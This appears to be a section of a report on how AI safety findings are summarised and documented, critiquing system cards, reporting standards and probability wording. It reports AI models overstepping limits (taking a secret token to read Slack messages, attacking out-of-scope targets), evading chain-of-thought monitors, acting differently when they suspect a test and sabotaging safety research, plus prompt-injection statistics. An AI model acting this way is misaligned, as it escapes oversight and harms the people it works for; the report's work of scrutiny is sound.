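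OpenAI's third point is that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misaligned behaviour. The link leads to section 8.6 of the card, where OpenAI describes the test. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation as it was up to the last turn, and had both models produce that turn while an AI program simulated the responses of their tools. An AI monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, like deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), so "roughly half" is correct.

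Other facts in the section make the result less certain. In 9.6% of runs, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is a good check, but it can't catch suspicions that a model doesn't put into words. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI cautions that the simulation is more informative about risks inside the company than about use by customers.

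OpenAI identified misalignment in the simulation by judging the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. But according to point 5, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, so the monitor could have failed to flag some of Astra's bad behaviour. The effect may be small, since serious cases often involve visible actions, such as when Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI does not estimate the effect in section 8.6, and someone who reads the seven points as separate findings has no reason to ask about it.

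Section 8.8 includes two outside assessments that the overview leaves out. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. With a clearer ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and it is unclear how much this affected the results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with Astra. Astra showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

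The two copies of point 3 also no longer match. On September 9, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations in the card's alignment chapter. The card's copy of the point now ends with a sentence that directs readers to those limitations, including the effects of evaluation awareness. The standalone overview's copy lacks that sentence, so the warning doesn't reach people who read only the short document, who need it most.

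The fifth point, weaker monitoring, is the frankest part of the overview, but the reader still has to open the card to learn the size of the change. OpenAI told its models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as in alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with such control might also be able to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI notes in the overview that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but it reports in the card that monitors also learned less from Astra's reasoning without that instruction. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it cut its reasoning short, which occasionally let it escape a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

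Point 6, on browsing and office work, has no links, so a reviewer has to search for the relevant sections. OpenAI writes that Astra is "significantly more robust" to prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads. In section 5.2, Astra's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time in OpenAI's own test, up from 96.23%. The test uses GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models against such attacks, so a high score is not very surprising. An outside company, Gray Swan, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection and estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Both results support the claim, but a business whose AI agent reads emails from strangers would plan very differently for a 0.21% failure rate than for an 8.5% one.

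OpenAI also writes that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions at work. Section 8.4 has two sets of results for this. On deliberately tricky tasks, Astra caused a misaligned outcome 3.4% of the time and Sol 18.8%. But users get both models with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask for approval. With the policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%, and neither model took any destructive action. Astra still does better, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI doesn't make clear in the overview which comparison it means.

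The card supports all three points. Someone who read only the overview would know which way each result went, but would have little idea how large or how uncertain the differences were.

### Rules for a summary that reviewers can trust

These rules come from the cases above and from the medical trials. Nobody has tested them together on AI documents.

1. Decide what the summary will cover before the results are in, and keep to the same list for every model. It should include each capability threshold, each serious incident and each important test on which the new model did worse than the last one. A drug facts box has a place for harms whether or not the drug turns out to have many.
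2. Give counts and rates instead of "significantly". If the developer tested the model in several set-ups, lead with the one that users will have, and name it.
3. Put the best evidence against a claim next to the claim. If an outside tester doubts that the results mean much, the summary should include that doubt.
4. Link every point to the exact section that supports it. Where one point weakens the evidence for another, as point 5 does for point 3, say so in both.
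5. Update the summary whenever the full document changes, in every place where it appears, and record both changes in the same log.
6. Have someone who did not write the summary check it from the bottom up. They should pick the least favourable results in the full document and ask whether a reader of the summary would be surprised by them. Checking only that each sentence in the summary is true would miss whatever the writer left out.

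The obvious objection is that a summary with all this in it won't be short. Here is how OpenAI's third point might look under these rules:

> In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, our monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra more often showed signs of detecting the test (9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol), and it reveals less in the reasoning that the monitor reads (point 5). The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Outside testers saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets in simulated hacking contests. See sections 8.6 and 8.8.

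This version has 74 words, and OpenAI's has about 85. It makes room by leaving out general statements that a reviewer could not have checked, such as the claim that Astra is "a significant step forward in model alignment".

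## Linking each safety claim to its evidence

A reference such as "see section 8.6" shows a reviewer where the evidence is, but not how it supports the claim. To judge that, the reviewer has to trace the claim through the threshold it refers to, the test, the model version tested, the elicitation, the result, the comparison used to interpret the result, the result's limits, and the decision the developer based on it. A problem at any one of these steps can leave the claim unsupported.

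### Model M in nine fields

A developer can put the whole chain in one place by writing a short record for each test. The entries in the record below come from the four passages about Model M.

| Field | What the reviewer needs | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact assertion and the model it covers | The released Model M does not reach the expert threshold |
| Threshold | The result that would make the claim false | A score at or above the experts' median |
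| Test | What the model had to do | 100 questions; no example given |
| Model version | Which version took the test | An earlier version |
| Elicitation | Tools, prompts and attempts | No tools; prompts and attempts not stated |
| Result | The score | 48 correct |
| Comparison | Something to measure the score against | Experts' median of 50%; the experts' number and tools not stated |
| Limits | Why the result might not hold | No result for the released version, or for any version with tools |
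| Decision | What the developer did because of the verdict | Not stated |

Reviewers no longer have to rely on memory to spot the weakness, because the claimed version and the tested version are now three rows apart instead of 136 pages. The record also shows gaps that were easy to miss in the original passages. If the experts could use software and the model couldn't, 48 against 50 makes the model look weaker than it is. The developer doesn't mention any decision, so a reviewer can't tell how much depends on the verdict.

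A developer could still fill in every row truthfully and leave the claim as it was. So the form should also require the developer to state whether the tested version matches the version in the claim and, if not, to explain why the result carries over. Model M's developer has no good explanation, so it would have to run the test again on the released version, with tools, or narrow the claim to what it tested. If there was no time for another test before release, the cautious course would be to treat Model M as if it had reached the threshold.

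### Safety cases and their diagrams

A record like this works for one test, but many safety claims rest on several tests and on assumptions that no test covers. A safety case is a structured argument that links a top safety claim to sub-claims and evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to borrow the idea.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used style, each claim is a rectangle. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which is the reason the smaller claims underneath together support the larger one. Circles at the bottom stand for evidence, rounded boxes give context such as a definition, and ovals hold assumptions. A small diamond under a claim means the writer has not yet supported it. Another style, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, mostly uses just the three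 elements in its name.

For Model M, the top rectangle would contain the claim from page 3, and the strategy would be to compare the model's score with the experts'. That strategy works only if four smaller claims are all true:

1. The 100 questions are a fair measure of the dangerous task.
2. The tested version was at least as capable as the released one.
3. The testers brought out the most the model could do.
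4. The model scored below the experts' median.

Only the last of these four claims has supporting evidence. The developer has offered none for the first two, and the lack of tools counts against the third. An honest writer would have to put diamonds under the first three rectangles.

The tree shows more clearly than the record that the score is worth very little unless the other three claims hold. But a tree can only show the gaps its writer thought of. A developer that never considered whether the version mattered would draw one claim with one circle under it, and the tree would look complete, so the reviewer still has to ask which sub-claims are missing.

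The evidence that such diagrams help people judge an argument is weak. No experiment appears to have given one group of reviewers an AI safety case as a diagram and another group the same case as prose, then counted the flaws each group found. Research on signalling and split attention suggests diagrams might help, since a tree shows how the parts relate and keeps related claims together. But those studies measured how much students learned from sound material, and spotting a bad argument is a different skill. A tree for a real model could also run to hundreds of boxes, which readers would have to search through. For now, it seems reasonable to use a small diagram for each risk, with one level of sub-claims and a test record behind every circle, though an indented list might work just as well.

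### STREAM and the missing criteria

Of the standard formats researchers have proposed for reporting AI tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering the whole chain. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test is about, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's scores, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the interpretation of the results. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point.

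One criterion requires the developer to state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In a sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. For the same reason, a score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill. The test can therefore rule out expert skill but can't confirm it, and readers who don't know this could easily mistake a high score for proof of danger.

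STREAM gives credit only for information in the document itself. Model M's developer defined the threshold in a separate framework, so it would have to copy the definition into the card to get credit.

McCaslin and colleagues checked the standard by collecting comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people use a near-final version of the standard to score two recent model reports, and then clarified its wording.

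*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) then applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the write-up separately before all three settled the differences, and the companies could object before the scores became final. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, so they knew what it meant but were not neutral about its value.

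Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. The best write-ups of single tests met 11. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

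Reed and colleagues show how much a missing comparison can matter. In the Gemini report, Google compared the model's weapons-related scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

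The other case involves the same virology test, made by the research group SecureBio. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on questions with a single right answer, which looks like no progress. When SecureBio asked both models to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this recommended format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it. OpenAI named the format it used but didn't warn that the easier questions might hide a difference between the models.

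### Audit Cards, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people who ran the test, whom STREAM covers only briefly. An audit card states who the auditors are, what expertise they have, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The writer must also give justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. These details change how far a reader should trust a finding. For example, Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and a reviewer who knows this will expect less from Apollo's results.

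Staufer and colleagues drew the format from 25 papers, refined it through interviews with ten experts, and used it to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the testers evaluated (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity, which covers the choice and payment of auditors (0.15). None stated when its findings would go out of date. Existing rules give developers little reason to do better, since only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for reports to describe auditors' access and resources.

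In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose something much shorter, a single table of a model's main results that also lists the languages tested, the benchmark and metric behind each score, the prompting style, safety tests and any outside risk assessment. They based the card on 68 papers and filled it in for three models from public documents, which was slow work. For OLMo 2, a small open model, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets, so they could not tell how it did on toxicity or bias. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric or the prompting behind any of the benchmark scores.

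The three cards also show a problem with blank fields. Dhar and colleagues write "N.A" for missing information, but they also write it where a different style of prompting made a column irrelevant. When they didn't know how a developer had prompted the model, they put the score under "alternative prompting", and a reader will take that placement as fact. A form for reviewers should have separate entries for "not done", "not reported", "withheld" and "does not apply", because each calls for a different response.

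Evaluation Cards are a separate project, despite the name. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathers published results rather than asking developers to fill in a form. The software works out which model and test each result belongs to, and flags missing test settings, thin documentation, the source of the score and disagreements between sources. Readers can choose a research view, which lists the missing settings by name, or a summary view of the same record, which describes them in a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

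Ghosh and colleagues ran the software on results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the distinct results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature (how random the model's answers are) or the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the 5% margin that Ghosh and colleagues allowed. GPT-5's published scores on one mathematics benchmark range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

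Some of these figures are easy to misread. A missing temperature setting makes a result hard to repeat exactly, but doesn't make it wrong. The software identified only 77.4% of a sample of benchmark names correctly, so some of the disagreements may be between results from different tests. The typical benchmark's documentation was only 10.7% complete, probably because the software had a documentation card for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% complete for those without, so the typical benchmark is one without a card.

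The table compares the four formats. The last column comes from applying each one to Model M on paper.

| Format | Covers | Distinctive request | How its designers checked it | Would it expose Model M's gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Scores that rule an ability in or out | 23 expert comments; five trial scorers; three reports scored | Yes, through its questions on version and elicitation |
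| Audit Cards | Any evaluation or audit | Who tested, with what access and pay | 25 papers; ten interviews; 20 reports scored | Probably, under scope and limitations |
| EvalCards | One model's main results | Languages and prompting for each score | 68 papers; three completed cards | No, because scores have no column for the version |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results, collected automatically | The exact test behind each score, and rival scores | 52 papers; interviews; an audit of about 102,000 results | Only if the published score names the version |

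None of these checks tested how many readers would notice an unsupported claim. Dhar and colleagues propose such a test, and acknowledge that their format's usefulness "remains to be established through empirical validation". Ghosh and colleagues report that one interviewee called the time saved "huge", but they recruited their interviewees through their own networks, and an opinion about time saved isn't evidence of better judgement.

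### The case against more forms

Forms take time to fill in, and developers usually write these documents under pressure to release. Eighteen of STREAM's criteria can apply to each test separately, so a card with 60 tests could need more than a thousand answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a developer who has run a rigorous test already knows the answers, and that many take only a few sentences. They also supply a three-page template. However, they designed STREAM and are judging the workload of their own form. Staufer and colleagues are more cautious about their own proposal, and expect that detailed reporting could be hard for small organisations and for auditors in a hurry.

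Automatic collection avoids the writing, and Ghosh and colleagues chose it partly because earlier forms of this kind had not caught on. But software can only collect what somebody has published. For Model M, it would find the score but might miss the note about the version. Developers could instead reduce the work by writing full records only for the tests a verdict depends on and giving each of the others one row in a table. They would have to declare which tests the verdict depends on, which would help reviewers anyway.

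A more serious worry is box-ticking, because all of these formats reward disclosure, and a company can disclose its testing fully even when the testing is bad. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to a report whose writers said that nobody had reviewed their work and justified the lack of review. That is fair as a score for openness, because the reader has learned something important. The danger is that a company will add up such marks and present the total as a sign of safety. Ghosh and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and refuse to give grades for that reason, although they accept that they can't prevent the misreading.

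Precise questions make box-ticking harder. McCaslin and colleagues rejected vague questions such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and instead asked what experience the test's writers had or whether anyone independent had checked the answer key. A developer can answer the vague question with filler, but one that had neither used experienced writers nor had the key independently checked would have to lie to satisfy the precise ones.

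The last objection is that developers can't safely publish everything. A detailed weapons question could help an attacker, and a published test loses its value if later models learn the answers in training. McCaslin and colleagues show that a redacted question can still be informative. They blacked out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in their sample question, but readers can still see that the model had to produce a detailed protocol, that a good answer contained four steps of about 600 words in all, and that the question was of average difficulty. If some details are too sensitive even for this approach, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Readers then have to trust that body, so it should specify what it saw and whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion, rather than just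 state that it has "reviewed the relevant material."

### Regressions under a reassuring heading

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents the main findings of a review by a Norwegian research centre. The reviewers compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged only the documentation and did not test the models. Michael Riegler, who led the work, also co-wrote the Evaluation Cards paper.

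According to Simula, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, private methods, large amounts of computing power or set-ups that customers can't get. The reviewers found similar practices at other companies, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about competitors' scores and about contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data). A developer may have good reasons to use a private set-up, but it could still label the score as one that outsiders can't check and print the score from a public set-up next to it.

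The reviewers criticise more sharply how the card presents results that got worse. The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model also became worse at resisting prompt injections and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but Simula thought it did so quietly and beneath a reassuring headline.

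The card's summary partly supports this. Anthropic opens the paragraph on harmful requests by saying that the models "perform similarly to our previous models". Two sentences later, it reports "some regressions" in responses about suicide and self-harm. Anyone who finishes the paragraph will see the regressions, but readers who take their main idea from the first sentence, as people tend to do, will conclude that the models perform much as earlier ones did.

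Anthropic adds that it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. A company that builds a counselling service directly on the model would presumably not get the fix. In a record with the fields above, the "model version" row would have to show whether a result applies to the model alone or to the model inside the app, so the company would see at once which result applied to its service.

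The finding about safety research is a different kind of problem. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and referred readers to the relevant section of the card. Anthropic based that statement on its own automated assessment. The statement can be true even if the model did much worse in the Institute's test, which measures something different. Readers need to see both results together to know that the reassuring one is incomplete.

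Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Scores from a model without this safeguard can't support claims about the performance those users get. The reviewers count the safeguard among a few choices that appear specific to Anthropic. They don't include the regressions, because they found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

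### Stable names for sections and tests

Reviewers often find evidence by searching for a word, which works only if developers use the same word. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across documentation for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. A few very long system cards may account for much of the 947, but they are unlikely to explain the 97 names for usage. Somebody who searches 100 cards for "intended use" will wrongly conclude that many developers left that information out.

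Mamirov and colleagues justify using Hugging Face cards by citing an earlier study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 cards from the site. They treat that study as showing that the site's cards are representative of AI documentation more widely. The site is a reasonable place to study naming, but a less obvious guide to frontier safety documents, because few of its models need a chapter on weapons.

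Mamirov and colleagues also had three AI models rate how fully developers had documented 50 models, for less than three dollars in total. Their scale gives safety topics the most weight. The largest gap was in information on deceptive behaviour, where developers lost 148 of a possible 200 points. Anthropic was among the developers that scored about 80%. The emphasis Simula complained about could not have affected that score, because the AI raters judged whether information was present and detailed, and the regressions were reported in detail.

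Two scores under the same test name may also not be comparable. The virology test in the o3 and Gemini reports, for example, was an early variant whose questions differed somewhat from those in the final version. Ghosh and colleagues address this problem by recording a full path for every score. For a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", the path lists the family of benchmarks, the collection that published the score, the particular benchmark (MATH-500), the subset of questions and the scoring rule. Similar paths in system cards would let a reviewer tell a renamed test from a dropped one.

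Numbers become inconsistent as easily as names do when writers keep them in several places. The Evaluation Cards paper gives both 101,843 and 101,955 as its number of results, and both ten and 12 as its number of interviews. Mamirov and colleagues describe a framework as having 23 subsections but list 36. If researchers who study reporting make these mistakes in short papers, developers will make them in 200-page reports. As one remedy, Mamirov and colleagues suggest publishing the core facts as structured data as well as text. Developers could then generate their tables and summaries from that data.

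### Records of what changed

Corrections are a good sign if readers can see what changed. OpenAI dated its September 9 addition to the GPT-6 Astra card but didn't update the copy in the separate overview. Anthropic's change log for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card lists edits by section number, including a rewritten description of a safeguard in section 1.5. A complete entry would give the date, the section, the old and new wording, the reason, and whether the change affects any safety claim. Reviewers still need dated copies of earlier versions because some edits may not be logged.

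Changes between cards also need to be linked to their evidence. When Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in the September 2026 card, it gave the old and new ratings, the reason for the change, and a reference to the Risk Report in two sentences. A reviewer who had never seen an earlier card could tell what had changed and where to read the argument.

Test results also need an expiry condition, but Staufer and colleagues found none in the 20 reports they reviewed. They suggest that a result should expire after, for example, substantial further training or a change to the system's components or use. If Model M's developer had written "valid until the next round of training" beside the score of 48, the score would have expired before anyone could cite it on page 3.

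## Stating risk and uncertainty in words, numbers and charts

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 and as "low" in its September card for the next model in the line, Claude Opus 5.5. A change log can record the new rating, but a reviewer also wants to know how much the risk went up.

### From "very low" to "low"

In section 2.4 of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic concludes that the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" from its models' misaligned actions is very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Neither passage includes a number or a range, so readers can tell that the rating went up but not by how much.

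The word "remains" is accurate, because Anthropic had already changed the rating in its August Risk Report. But a reader who goes from one Opus card to the next without reading that report won't learn from the sentence that the rating changed. The two ratings may also describe different events, since "catastrophic" harm is presumably rarer than "significantly harmful" outcomes.

Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty", which could mean that its best estimate of the risk rose, say from 1% to 3% (all numbers here are invented), or that the estimate stayed at 1% while the range around it widened from 0.5–2% to 0.2–8%. A regulator might demand stronger safeguards in the first case and more investigation in the second, but the word "low" could describe the risk in both. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, described the risks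 as still low but not as low as before, which sounds more like the first case.

The risk had also risen earlier without a change of label. Anthropic rated it "very low, but higher" than before for Mythos Preview, and in June rated it "very low" for Claude Sonnet 5, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) called the overall risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible", and in the next sentence described several of the threats that make it up as "low". One part of a risk can't be larger than the whole, so "low" can't have meant more than "very low" there. Until Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, people who read only that summary had no figure to show them that "low" was a mistake.

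### How people read probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the words it uses for probability. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the words that way. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

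People differed widely in how they read the same word, and their answers often fell outside the IPCC's definitions even when they had the table. Answers were closer to the definitions when the sentence included the numbers. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and numbers beside the words again helped. If the same happens with safety reports, readers will take "very unlikely" to mean a larger risk than the developer intended.

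In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with the probability words that American intelligence agencies use. They assigned 924 people online to one of four formats. When the range was in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", 66% of answers matched the official meaning on average, compared with 32% when readers had no guide. A table that readers could click to open and a range that appeared when they pointed at the word both made little difference. Pop-up definitions may still be useful for technical terms like "CB-2", but a probability range should always be visible.

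Readers can answer correctly in the bracketed format by doing little more than repeating the range already on the page, so the 66% match rate doesn't show that they could reason with it. About a third of answers still didn't match, which is more surprising.

Even experts who agree on a phrase can mean different probabilities by it. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he and his colleagues had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" for the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951. Kent had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is one anecdote, but these people had written the estimate, so they should have understood it better than any outside reader.

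*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) found that people assigned higher probabilities to the same probability phrase when the outcome was more severe. A reader may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a chapter on weapons than in a chapter on factual errors.

### Percentages, frequencies and denominators

When a developer has measured how often something happens, it can report a rate, but the format affects how well readers understand it. *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) pooled 35 studies of patients and health professionals. People understood frequencies, such as "7 in 1,000", better than percentages, by 0.69 standard deviations. None of the studies included policymakers, so the size of the benefit may be different for regulators.

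To give a frequency, a writer also has to state what they counted. In the Opus 5 summary, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get round restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". The sentence gives no total, so readers can't tell whether this means ten incidents or ten thousand. A completion is a single response by the model, and a long coding task can involve many. If each task took 200 completions and no task had more than one incident, a rate of 1 in 10,000 completions would be 1 in 50 tasks.

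A comparison between models needs to give both the old and the new rate. Suppose a model's failure rate on a safety test rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. All the wordings below describe that change accurately.

| Wording | What the reader still can't tell |
|---|---|
| Failures are seven times as common | Whether failures are rare or frequent |
| Failures rose by six per 1,000 runs | Whether they were already common |
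| The model passed 99.3% of runs, down from 99.9% | Nothing about the rates, but the sevenfold rise is easy to miss |
| Failures rose from 1 to 7 per 1,000 runs | How many runs the developer did |

Akl and colleagues found that changes in risk seemed larger to readers, and persuaded them more, when stated in relative rather than absolute terms, though readers understood both about equally well. A developer could therefore make a model look better without writing anything false by reporting improvements in relative terms and regressions in absolute terms. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. This is a relative figure, so a reviewer needs the two underlying rates to interpret it.

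Whether six more failures per 1,000 tasks matters depends on how the model is used. If it does a million such tasks a day, that means 6,000 more failures daily. It also depends on whether the test was large enough to rule out chance. If the developer ran each model 1,000 times and saw one failure and then seven, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. With 10,000 runs each, and ten failures against 70, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

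Even a detailed table can leave out the total number of attempts. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. The surrounding text mentions 41 software flaws, five trials for each and two ways of running the test. This probably makes 410 attempts per model, for success rates of about 24% and 32%. But if the five trials were split between the two set-ups, each model made only 205 attempts and the rates were twice as high. Stating the total beside each count, as in "99 of 410", would have removed the ambiguity.

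The denominator should also stay the same throughout a document. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people judged a cause of death as riskier when told it kills 1,286 people in 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 in 100. The first rate is about half the second, but its number of deaths looks bigger.

### The error margin on Model M's score

Model M answered 48 of 100 questions correctly, and the experts' median was 50%. If the developer gave it another 100 questions of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score. The usual way to estimate this variation is to calculate the standard error:

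√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05, or five percentage points

A 95% margin is about twice the standard error on either side, so the plausible range is roughly 38% to 58%. The experts' median is well inside that range, so the test couldn't show that Model M is below the median even if the developer had tested the right version with the right tools. A model exactly level with the median would score 48% or lower about 38% of the time.

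With 100 questions, Model M would have to score about 40% or lower for the whole range to fall below 50%. The developer would need about 2,400 questions to distinguish a true score of 48% from 50%. The experts' median is also an estimate, which further weakens the comparison. If it comes from eight people, another eight might well have a median of 45% or 55%.

The formula treats each question as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, which a model tends to get right or wrong together. Allowing for this can make the standard error more than three times as large.

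An error margin covers only chance. It leaves out weak elicitation, a model that holds back on purpose, and questions that don't reflect the real task. If software tools would have added 15 points to Model M's score, then "38% to 58%" is a fair estimate of what the model can do without tools, but it understates what users could do with it. More questions would narrow the range without correcting this error. Developers should therefore list the known sources of bias next to the margin and say whether each one probably raises or lowers the score. Most problems with dangerous-capability tests make a model look weaker than it is.

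Anthropic reports a margin for its overall capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Opus 5 scored 162.1, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic calls the Opus 5 score "nominally the highest" it has measured but "statistically indistinguishable" from the Mythos 5 score. This wording is a good model for reporting a small difference. The intervals may be too narrow, though, because Anthropic calculated them by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Samples that share so many benchmarks differ less than independent ones would. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half the usual width.

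### Charts of how well a model performs

Many safeguards sort things into two groups, such as requests to block and requests to allow. The standard chart for this is a confusion matrix, which compares the system's decisions with the right answers. Here is one for an invented filter that checks 1,000 biology requests.

| | Filter blocked it | Filter let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request | 18 | 2 |
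| Harmless request | 49 | 931 |

This filter is right on 949 of 1,000 requests, or 94.9%. Only 20 of the requests were dangerous, so a filter that never blocked anything would be right 98% of the time, and accuracy alone is useless here. Readers need the table to see that the filter caught 18 of the 20 dangerous requests and that most of the requests it blocked were harmless.

In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues studied how people without technical training read these tables. They interviewed seven people and surveyed 102. Readers were confused by terms such as "false positive" and by the layout. They didn't know in which direction to read the table, how the groups related to one another or which quantities to compare. In an experiment with 483 people, the researchers then tested alternative versions for an algorithm that predicts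 whether a defendant will reoffend. Replacing the general terms with words from the situation helped, and flow charts improved people's answers the most.

A flow chart of the same information would start with 1,000 requests, split them into 20 dangerous and 980 harmless ones, and then split each group by what the filter did. The study tested members of the public on a single algorithm, so it is only indirect evidence about regulators. But many reviewers have no background in machine learning, and the plain labels take no extra effort to use.

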